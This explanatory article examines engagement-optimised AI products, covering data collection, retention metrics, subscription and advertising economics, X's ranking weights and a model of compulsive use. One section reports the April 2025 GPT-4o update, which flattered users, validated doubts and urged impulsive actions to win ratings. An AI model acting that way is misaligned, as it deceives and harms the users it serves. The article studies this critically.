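# Engagement-optimised AI products and their effects on users' attention and dependence

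## What engagement-optimised AI products are

An engagement-optimised AI product is a consumer service, such as a video feed or a chatbot, whose operator trains, ranks or designs it so that people use it more. Engagement means measured use, such as minutes spent, messages sent, clicks and daily visits. The three most relevant kinds of product here are recommendation feeds, which choose the next post or video for each user; general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer questions and carry out tasks; and AI companions, which are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. People disagree about which products deserve the label. A sensible first step is to examine the records each operator keeps, since an operator can only optimise what it measures.

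### What three products record

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, plays one short video after another. According to TikTok's public explanation, the feed draws on the videos a person has watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, and their device's region, language and operating system. TikTok's models use these records to estimate how likely the person is to like a given video, share it, finish it, skip it or watch it for a certain time. The videos with the best combined scores go into the feed. Viewing time counts even if the user presses nothing, and past searches count too, according to *Control your scroll*, TikTok's leaflet for users. In January 2026 the company's US privacy policy added the duration and frequency of use, according to Open Terms Archive's *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*.

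Much of OpenAI's record of a ChatGPT user is what that person typed. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, along with the features people use, when they use them and the feedback they give on replies. For people on the Free and Go plans, it also collects a history of the ads they view or engage with. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

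Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its records are unusually easy to inspect because its own researchers published them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. The data for each reply included its place in the conversation, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user had asked for a different reply, and any star rating the user gave. Character.AI, a similar service, collects chats, voice recordings, posted images and users' interests, according to an automated assessment of its privacy policy by Terms.Law (2026). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that parents can see reports of how long a child has spent on Character.AI, so the service must also log time.

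The companion's record is the most intimate of these because users may tell a companion their mood directly, while TikTok has to infer it from a skipped video.

### Retention, proxy signals and A/B tests

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. Irvine and colleagues at Chai define "day X" retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. If 10,000 people start on 1 March and 1,500 of them chat on 31 March, day-30 retention is 15%. The researchers call retention the overall metric that commercial operators often aim to optimise, but they find it awkward because measuring day-30 retention requires the company to keep the same users assigned to the same chatbot for thirty days.

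Engineers therefore look for a quicker measure, called a proxy signal, which is easy to record and stands in for what the designer wants. Chai wanted engaging replies but had no direct record of which replies were engaging, so its researchers tried several proxies. In one version, they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message. In another, they counted a reply as a failure if the user asked to regenerate it. These are guesses about what behaviour means. A person may write again out of irritation, or stop because they already have what they needed. The proxies also depend on a chain of assumptions: that another message shows interest, that interest means the user will return next month, and that a returning user is a satisfied customer.

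An A/B test is an experiment in which the operator randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. At Chai, one group talked to a chatbot, while another talked to the same chatbot with an added model that scored several possible replies and sent the most promising one. The added model raised the average length of a conversation by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Because users were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the change altered what they did, but not evidence of whether they were glad of it afterwards.

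OpenAI also tests an update on a small number of users before releasing it. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### Heavy use, tuned use and use that is hard to stop

People often confuse three claims about these products that each need separate evidence: that people use a product a lot, that its maker tuned it to be used a lot, and that people cannot easily stop.

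Heavy use alone doesn't show that a product is optimised for engagement. In 2026 Google built AI Mode, a chatbot-style way of searching, into its main search service, and more than a billion people took it up "almost overnight", according to *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026). Google had put the product in front of people who were already searching, so the number of users doesn't show that Google tuned AI Mode to keep them there.

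Whether a product is tuned for engagement depends on what its maker did, and the evidence lies in the maker's objectives, internal documents and tests. Chai published such evidence itself. An internal TikTok document, leaked to the New York Times in 2021, gave the company's "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users. According to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report, the recommender was optimised for retention and time spent. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*.

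ChatGPT is harder to classify. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the same post treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and the company also considers usage patterns when it tests new models. Tracking usage is different from training a model to increase it, but once usage helps decide which version is released, it can shape the product even if nobody intended to hold users' attention.

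Whether people can stop is a fact about users, and judging it requires comparing what they do with what they mean to do. Someone who spends two hours a night with a companion and is content with that is a heavy user, but someone who meant to spend ten minutes, keeps trying to cut down and loses sleep over it has what researchers call problematic use, which is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. Usage logs do not distinguish between these two people, so Chai's 30% gain would look the same whether the additional returning users were all delighted or all regretted it.

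None of the three claims implies the others. Many apps tuned for retention fail to retain users, and a lonely person could come to depend on a chatbot whose developers never looked at retention data.

### From Herbert Simon to chatbots

The idea underlying these products dates back at least to 1971, when Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, pointed out that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He complained that designers of information systems assumed information was scarce and supplied more of it, when people needed help filtering out the unimportant.

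Newspapers and broadcasters that sold advertising already made money from this scarcity of attention by gathering an audience with cheap or free material and charging advertisers to reach it. In the 1990s, writers such as Thomas Davenport and Michael Goldhaber adopted the terms "attention economy" and "economics of attention", and in the 2010s social media and online advertising turned the idea into a very large business. Television networks had estimated their audiences by sampling households, but websites could log every visitor, and their operators could train models on those logs.

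Machine-learned feeds are, in a way, the filters Simon asked for. TikTok's recommender starts with a large pool of videos and rules out most of them before the user sees any. But it selects videos by how likely the user is to interact with them, whereas Simon wanted filters to select by importance. Much of the argument about feeds is over how closely these two criteria match.

Chatbots changed what developers could optimise. A feed can only select from existing videos, while a chatbot composes each reply for one person, so its developers can adjust tone, length, warmth and readiness to agree. The Chai experiments of 2023 applied two of the feed's measures, length of use and return, to chatbot conversations. Advertising, the older practice, has now reached chatbots too. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT had an ad-supported free tier and ads in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's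 *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

### Two senses of attention

Davenport and Beck defined attention as "focused mental engagement on a particular item of information". Products capture this kind of attention, and minutes of use and numbers of messages are rough measures of it. Another everyday sense of attention is vigilance, which for a user means being ready to notice errors, check answers and decide when to stop relying on a system.

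A design can raise the first and lower the second because some interruptions also give people a moment to think about what they are doing. The end of a page is a chance to decide whether to go on. Infinite scroll removes that chance by loading more material, and autoplay does the same by starting the next video unasked. With a chatbot, the interruption is often doubt about an answer, because checking it usually means leaving the conversation. A reply that agrees with the user gives them less reason to check than one that contradicts them, and it may well earn a thumbs-up.

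In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. The released model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of good advice, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to reveal the problem.

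That is good evidence that a model can win users' approval without being reliable. It is weaker evidence about users' vigilance, because OpenAI did not report whether they checked the flattering model's answers less often. In its privacy policy, the company warns users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output. But the measures it named for its A/B tests were ratings, preferences and usage, none of which directly records whether users follow that advice.

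People rightly check a dependable tool less than an unreliable one, and an accurate chatbot deserves some of the trust it gets. Trust is a concern when it grows for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the chatbot's warmth or flattery.

### How many people use them

Counts of chatbot users go out of date within months. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. By 31 August OpenAI was reporting more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. In early November Adam Fry of OpenAI said the figure had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). A month later ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, DoNews's Chinese summary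 of a Bloomberg story. ChatGPT took less than four years to reach its first billion weekly users, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

Fry also said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but this claim deserves more caution. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

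Among feeds, TikTok had more than 200 million American users in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *New US TikTok Entity Triggers Privacy Alarm*. TikTok claims more than one billion monthly users worldwide, though that figure dates from about 2024. Figures for companion apps are older and vaguer. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues reported that Chai had "millions" of daily users. Any count of companion app users will also miss people who confide in a general chatbot. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

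Most of these totals come from the companies, and they measure different things. A monthly count will normally exceed a weekly one for the same product. A person who asks ChatGPT for one recipe in a week and a person who talks to it for three hours every night each add one to the weekly total, so the totals show how many people these designs reach but very little about how strongly they affect each person.

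### Exploited weakness or valued product

Critics think these products succeed partly by exploiting weak self-control. The European Commission took this view of TikTok in February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and says TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. According to SCL's summary, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), the Commission reasoned that a feed "rewards" users with new content, which strengthens the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduced self-control. If that is right, a user's willingness to watch one more video is poor evidence of a free choice, because the design has weakened their ability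 to refuse.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026). The findings were still preliminary in May, and the company could examine the Commission's files and reply in writing (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026).

The companies argue that people come back to things they value. OpenAI says that daily, weekly or monthly returns show ChatGPT to be "useful enough to come back to", and that people it really helps will choose to subscribe. Irvine and colleagues at Chai go further, arguing that a chatbot for idle conversation exists to be engaging, and that conversation length and return visits are therefore the right things to measure. The argument has some merit, since people don't accuse novelists of misconduct when readers stay up to finish their books.

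People return to good cafés and to slot machines, so return visits alone don't show whether a product is good for its users. That depends on whether people, thinking it over away from the screen, want to use the product as much as they do, and whether it makes their lives better or worse. OpenAI has partly acknowledged this. After the GPT-4o episode it said it was working to measure long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", and in August 2025 it began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Critics who cite hours of use also need more evidence, since someone can have good reason to spend many hours on a product.

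## How companies earn money from users' time

Whether a company gains when people use its product for longer depends on who pays it and for what. The owner of an ad-funded video feed earns a little from almost every extra minute. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot earns nothing from the extra minute and must pay for the computing. Large AI companies now often charge in several ways, so the same long conversation can make money on one plan and lose money on another.

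### Four ways of charging

Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, click on them or buy something. A feed can show another ad every few videos, so it earns more when people watch for longer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to a commentary from Advisor Perspectives (2026). A chatbot's advertising revenue depends less on how long people stay. Someone who asks which running shoes to buy and leaves after one reply may be worth more to an advertiser than someone who talks about their childhood for an hour. Search engines have made money from short visits for decades, so an advertising business can also grow through frequent visits from people who are about to buy something.

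A flat subscription brings in the same fee however much the subscriber uses the product. The company does best when people renew but use the product lightly within each month. Companion apps rely heavily on this model. Character.AI introduced a $9.99 monthly subscription in 2023, and Replika has sold its romantic-partner setting as part of a paid plan.

Replika has also sold virtual clothes for its characters through in-app purchases, which are small payments for extras inside an app. Mobile games relied on such purchases long before companion apps did, and a small minority of players typically accounts for most of the money. A company whose companion app had the same pattern would have an incentive to identify its most attached users and offer them something to buy when they feel closest to the character. This incentive is not evidence that any particular app does so.

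Under usage-based pricing, companies charge for the work a model does, usually by the amount of text it reads and writes. The customers are mostly businesses and software developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion from metered usage and subscriptions in the first half of 2026. Metered revenue doesn't require anybody's attention, because customers are also charged for programs that run unattended, such as one that repairs software overnight.

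Business customers who pay by the word can see the bill and compare it with a rival's, which is a check on any incentive the supplier has to make its models long-winded. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that, according to the filing, customers' cost per task is 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. The check works less well when the customer is a companion app. If the app's developer buys metered access to a model and its users talk for longer, the model's supplier earns more too, even though it never deals with those users.

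### When a longer chat pays

A simple formula covers most of these cases:

monthly profit per user = subscription fee + messages × (advertising revenue per message − computing cost per message)

The fee is zero for a free user, and advertising revenue is zero on an ad-free plan. For usage-based pricing, the price per message replaces advertising revenue in the formula. The table applies the formula to four plans, using only invented numbers.

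| Invented plan | Monthly fee | Ad revenue per message | Computing cost per message | Profit at 300 messages | Profit at 900 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with weak ads | $0 | 0.1¢ | 0.2¢ | −$0.30 | −$0.90 |
| Free, with strong ads | $0 | 0.4¢ | 0.2¢ | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| Cheap plan with ads | $8 | 0.4¢ | 0.2¢ | $8.60 | $9.80 |
| Ad-free plan, stronger model | $20 | 0¢ | 1¢ | $17.00 | $11.00 |

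An extra message makes the company money if it brings in more ad revenue than the reply costs, and loses it money if it brings in less. The subscription fee doesn't affect this because it stays the same however many messages a user sends. On the $20 monthly plan, each message costs the company a cent, so a subscriber who sent 2,000 in a month would use up the whole fee.

Free users of ChatGPT can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's notice about its advertising test, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). This trade makes sense for OpenAI if ads pay for part of the computing.

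The formula leaves out salaries and the cost of training models, and it treats all messages as alike. In practice, replies late in a long conversation tend to cost more because the model has more earlier text to process. Advertising revenue varies even more. During its test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, so a free user's long conversation about grief would have cost the company money and earned it nothing from ads. Under that rule, advertising doesn't directly reward OpenAI for the emotional conversations that most worry critics, but the company could still earn ad revenue if the person returned later to ask about a product such as a mattress.

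### Why renewals matter more than minutes

Companies that sell subscriptions track churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. If 10% cancel every month, then of 100 people who pay in the first month, 90 pay in the second, 81 in the third, and so on, for a total of 1,000 monthly payments, or ten per person. When churn is constant, the average stay in months is one divided by the churn rate, so at 8% churn it is 12.5 months.

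A fall of two percentage points in churn lengthens the average stay by a quarter. For the hypothetical subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, this raises lifetime profit from $170 to $212.50. Discouraging use would save the company much less. Even if that subscriber stopped sending messages altogether but kept paying, the company would save $3 a month, or $30 over ten months.

A subscription company can even profit from encouraging costly use if the use keeps people subscribed. Suppose a new feature doubles the subscriber's messages to 600 a month and cuts monthly churn to 8%, so the average subscription lasts 12.5 months. Monthly profit drops from $17 to $14, but total profit per subscriber comes to $175, slightly more than before. At 900 messages, the total would be only $137.50, and the feature would reduce profit. So such a company has reason to want its product to be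 part of people's routine, but also to worry about the small group who use it all day.

Real churn isn't constant. New subscribers usually cancel at a higher rate than old ones, so one divided by churn is only an approximation.

### Data, investors and habit

Heavy use also has value beyond a month's revenue, because companies can train models on the conversations, which rivals can't collect from the public web. Chai, for instance, trained its reply-scoring model on its own users' conversations. Additional chats are worth less once a company has many similar ones, but unusual conversations, corrections and complaints stay useful.

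Investors pay attention to user numbers because a free user who loses the company money today may subscribe or look at ads later. In June 2026, CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion, a figure that depends on future growth. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that a listing would put pressure on OpenAI to keep increasing revenue from its new advertising system. Investors who reward user growth also give a company a reason to accept the situation in the first row of the table, where every extra message loses money.

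Companies also benefit from habit. Most people won't compare four chatbots every time they have a question, and will probably open the one they used yesterday. A chatbot that remembers their job, their family and last month's plans is also tedious to replace. Companies therefore have a reason to spend money on becoming someone's first chatbot, for example through free offers to students. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as competing with human interaction as well as with other software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

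### Advertising in chatbots by late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. During the test, the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. Advertisers received total views and clicks but not users' chats. OpenAI did not show ads to users if they said they were under 18 or if it predicted that they were.

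OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. The company announced at the end of August that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the annual rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the higher rate will last, since the calculation scales a recent, unusually busy period up to a full year.

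Advertising revenue is still small for OpenAI, which has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Most of that must come from subscriptions, business contracts and metered access. The pre-holiday advertising rate of $2 billion a year, spread over the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT in a week, is about $1.67 per person per year. A Go subscriber pays that much in less than a week. The average includes people who see no ads, either because they are on more expensive plans or because their country doesn't have them. Even so, it suggests that in late 2026 OpenAI still gained far more from turning a free user into a subscriber than from keeping that person chatting for another half hour.

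Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reports in *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) that Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to target advertising since 16 December 2025. A working group at Japan's communications ministry, which reviewed how four large platforms handle user data, also found that Meta uses exchanges between Meta AI and users aged 18 or over for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Meta can therefore earn money from a chat without showing an ad beside it. If someone mentions a hiking trip, for example, Meta can show them an ad for boots later in a feed. In the formula, advertising revenue per message would have to include what the message adds to the value of ads elsewhere.

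In June 2026 Meta announced that it would use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise their feeds and its AI's replies. According to Gangwar's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026), users can switch off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

Anthropic has declined to sell any advertising. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's replies would give the company a reason to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to spread once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it earns its money from businesses and subscribers and can use the absence of ads as a selling point. But the argument is consistent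 with the arithmetic above, and Anthropic has kept to the policy so far. Its October 2026 filing lists no ad revenue and shows no sign of plans to sell ads.

Anthropic has promised to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its policy against advertising. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the stock market listing and Anthropic's large spending commitments could make the policy harder to maintain, while advertisers become more interested in Claude's users.

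### What OpenAI says and what it reportedly measured

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. Five months later, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it announced its plans for ads and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In the same passage, it said that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

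According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, however, daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In A/B tests before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, staff came to favour a version that brought users back more often. In October 2025, two months after the statement about time and clicks, Turley reportedly declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

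Both accounts can be true, because time spent and return visits are different measures. Someone who goes from using ChatGPT for 20 minutes on five days a week to 10 minutes every day spends 30 minutes less on it but is active on two more days. OpenAI openly tracks return visits, so that part of the reporting isn't in dispute, but the "Code Orange" and the 5% target rest on the newspaper's account. If that account is right, OpenAI's pledge covers less than a casual reader would assume, because a company can keep a promise not to maximise minutes while working hard to make its product a daily habit.

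In January 2026, before the first ad had appeared, Advisor Perspectives predicted that OpenAI would find its pledge on time spent harder to keep than its other advertising promises. No public evidence has settled the question since. Ads remain a small part of OpenAI's income, which gives some reason to doubt the prediction, but the pressure to break the pledge would grow if that share grew.

Outsiders can check some of this, including the prices, which plans carry ads and whether the ads are labelled. With technical skill, they can also inspect what a chatbot's website sends to other companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, did this and found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or chat links to outside trackers. When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services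 stayed active.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system writes the reply while another, which includes its own language model, interprets the chat and nominates possible ads. Researchers could check whether ads affect the replies by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, as long as both used the same model. Claims about how a company trains a model are much harder to test. Even if the two systems were perfectly separate, the company could have trained the model to write replies that bring people back, and only its internal records could show whether it had.

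OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures in its notice. Listing on the stock market will only partly fill such gaps in the evidence. OpenAI's June filing was confidential, while Anthropic's is public and shows where its money comes from. That is good evidence about incentives, but the revenue figures don't show what the company rewards its models for doing.

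### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

Defenders of paid chatbots reasonably argue that a subscriber's extra minutes cost the company money, so it has no motive to prolong a conversation. They add that because subscribers can cancel, the company has to be useful to them. OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it calls its goals "aligned" with those of its users.

Subscription services generally don't earn more when people who already pay spend more time on them. This is less true of free users. If a free plan has a daily limit, the people who keep reaching it are the most likely to upgrade, so heavy free use can lead to subscription sales even without ads.

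A subscription company gains from anything that makes people renew. People renew because a product is useful, but also because they forget to cancel, because all their notes are stored in it, or because they have grown attached to it. Attachment suits a subscription business particularly well, because ten minutes with an AI companion each night costs little to provide, and a user who feels that cancelling means losing a friend may keep paying for years. That user would not stand out in figures for time spent.

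*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of 18 American adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave interviews, and eight kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters, some without noticing. Money mattered to several of them, including one who couldn't afford $200 for therapy or even a reduced rate. The researchers note that a $20 monthly subscription can look attractive by comparison. Many participants worried about dependency, privacy or one-sided agreement but continued because the alternatives cost more or carried more social risk.

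Vecchione and colleagues conclude that commercial chatbots give users support but are designed to favour engagement over wellbeing. Their interviews support the first claim better than the second. The interviews show why a person might keep using a chatbot despite misgivings, but the researchers had no access to the companies' decisions and couldn't show that anyone had designed the products to have this effect. The study also can't show how common the pattern is, because it had only 18 volunteers, chosen because they already relied on chatbots. Participants also described benefits, such as having something to turn to when no therapist was available, and some set limits or stopped. The company would earn the same $20 whether a user renewed their subscription because the chatbot was helping, because they had nowhere else to go, or both.

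## How recommendation feeds are ranked and what they do to attention

Operators of ad-funded feeds gain from almost every extra minute of viewing, and they try to increase viewing time mainly through ranking, the procedure that determines what a user sees next. Most large platforms rank posts in broadly the same way. X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest to examine because it has published much of its code.

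### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When someone opens the For You feed on X, the system first gathers candidate posts from the accounts they follow and from the rest of the platform, according to the notes to X's May release (X, 2026). The rest of the platform has too many posts to examine closely, so X converts the user's past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

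Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. These include liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and pausing over the post ("dwelling"), as well as pressing "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. X no longer gives the model hand-written signals of a post's relevance, so the estimates come from patterns in what users have liked, replied to and shared.

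The system then combines these estimates into one score:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Actions that suggest displeasure have negative weights. After some corrections, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

Suppose a feed has two candidates left to rank, a quarrel about a football referee and a video on fixing a bicycle puncture. The numbers in this example are invented.

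| Action | Probability for the quarrel | Probability for the puncture video | Weight, version A | Weight, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 8% | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| Watch or read to the end | 40% | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Press "not interested" | 3% | 1% | −10 | −10 |

Under version A, the quarrel scores 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.95 and the puncture video scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.50, so the quarrel comes first. Version B keeps the same user, posts and predictions and changes only the weight for a reply. The quarrel now scores 0.31 and the puncture video 0.42, so the order reverses. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 3.6. The company could also reverse the order by keeping the reply weight at 10 and changing the weight for "not interested" from −10 to −40, which gives the quarrel 0.05 and the puncture video 0.20.

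The company running a feed has to decide how much weight to give a reply compared with a like. It can compare different weights in A/B tests, but it still has to choose what the tests measure, and a test that measures time spent will favour whichever weights keep people on the feed longest.

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its ranking weights, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of the 2023 release. Social Media Today reports that earlier documentation gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author would respond to a weight of 75. In a more recent release, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The newer figures deserve some caution because they come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted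 reading of the code.

As the blogger explains, the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and doesn't count what other people have done. Some users misread it and concluded from the weights for a like and a report that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a one in 10,000 chance that you will report a post, the report term takes 0.0234 off the score, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like adds. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect.

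The treatment of dwelling, or pausing over a post while scrolling, has changed too. Narayanan was pleased to find no sign that Twitter predicted it in the 2023 formula, because rewarding pauses promotes things people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. X's 2026 list of predictions includes dwelling. On the blogger's figures, each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a minute adds 0.24, about as much as a 48% chance of a like. The comparison is crude because the raw weights don't show how X scales its predictions, but it does indicate that just looking at a post now counts towards its ranking.

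The predicted probabilities come from models trained on earlier behaviour, which was itself partly a response to earlier rankings. If the user in the example joins the quarrel, their reply becomes part of their history, and the predicted chance that they will answer the next quarrel might rise from 8% to 10%. When engineers retrain the model, replies from many such users change its predictions for everyone. A puncture video that the feed left out produces no data that could correct the model if it underestimated the user's interest.

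Narayanan argues that people can learn the effects of this loop only through research on real users, not from published code. He also thought that privacy would generally prevent platforms from releasing their trained models. X has since released a small pre-trained version of its ranker. Outsiders can use it to run the whole procedure and see how a post gets its score, but they can't see how X's users would have behaved under different weights.

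### When more use means less benefit

A formula of this kind treats what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of what happens when that assumption is wrong. In the model, the platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

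"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want: Inconsistent Preferences and Engagement Optimization" compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive part, "system 1", which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered part, "system 2", which looks ahead. They treat the considered part's preferences as the person's real ones. When an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. The considered part decides whether to continue only when an item fails to trigger that impulse.

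Four quantities determine the outcome:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered part, for as long as it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered part still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. The researchers call this the content's "moreishness".

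On average, the user wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that they have had enough, but they keep going until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, and each costs them *W*, the value of the time. Adding the wanted and unwanted items together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

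The considered part of the user won't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. For example, if *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains half a point from each. Suppose the platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
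| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that looks only at session length would see steady gains over the first four rows, then abruptly lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. Their model could explain why some of the heaviest social media users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

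Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform improved its videos so that the considered part wanted 14 of them, with no moreishness, the session would again last 14 items, but the benefit would be 7 instead of 1. Real content usually has both moreishness and value, since a funny video can be hard to resist and also worth watching. Suppose that each item's value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and afterwards declines, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions are at their longest, nearly 19 items. Pursuing engagement therefore helps this user at first, but session lengths alone don't show when the benefit starts to fall.

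The researchers suggest that a platform could also ask people after each session whether they were happy with the time they spent, and check whether satisfaction falls as sessions lengthen, and it could count how many people open the app each day. If a change lengthens the average session but drives some users away, the extra length is probably unwanted.

Some people will object to treating the considered self as the real one. Someone who plans to spend the evening watching educational documentaries but watches funny dog videos instead may have had a better evening. The model also assumes that users know, on average, what a visit will be worth to them. If they are too optimistic, they will keep coming back even when the visits leave them worse off, and the platform won't see the departures that would have warned it of the problem. The numbers above are only illustrations, and applying the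 model to a real feed would require measuring its moreishness.

### Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications

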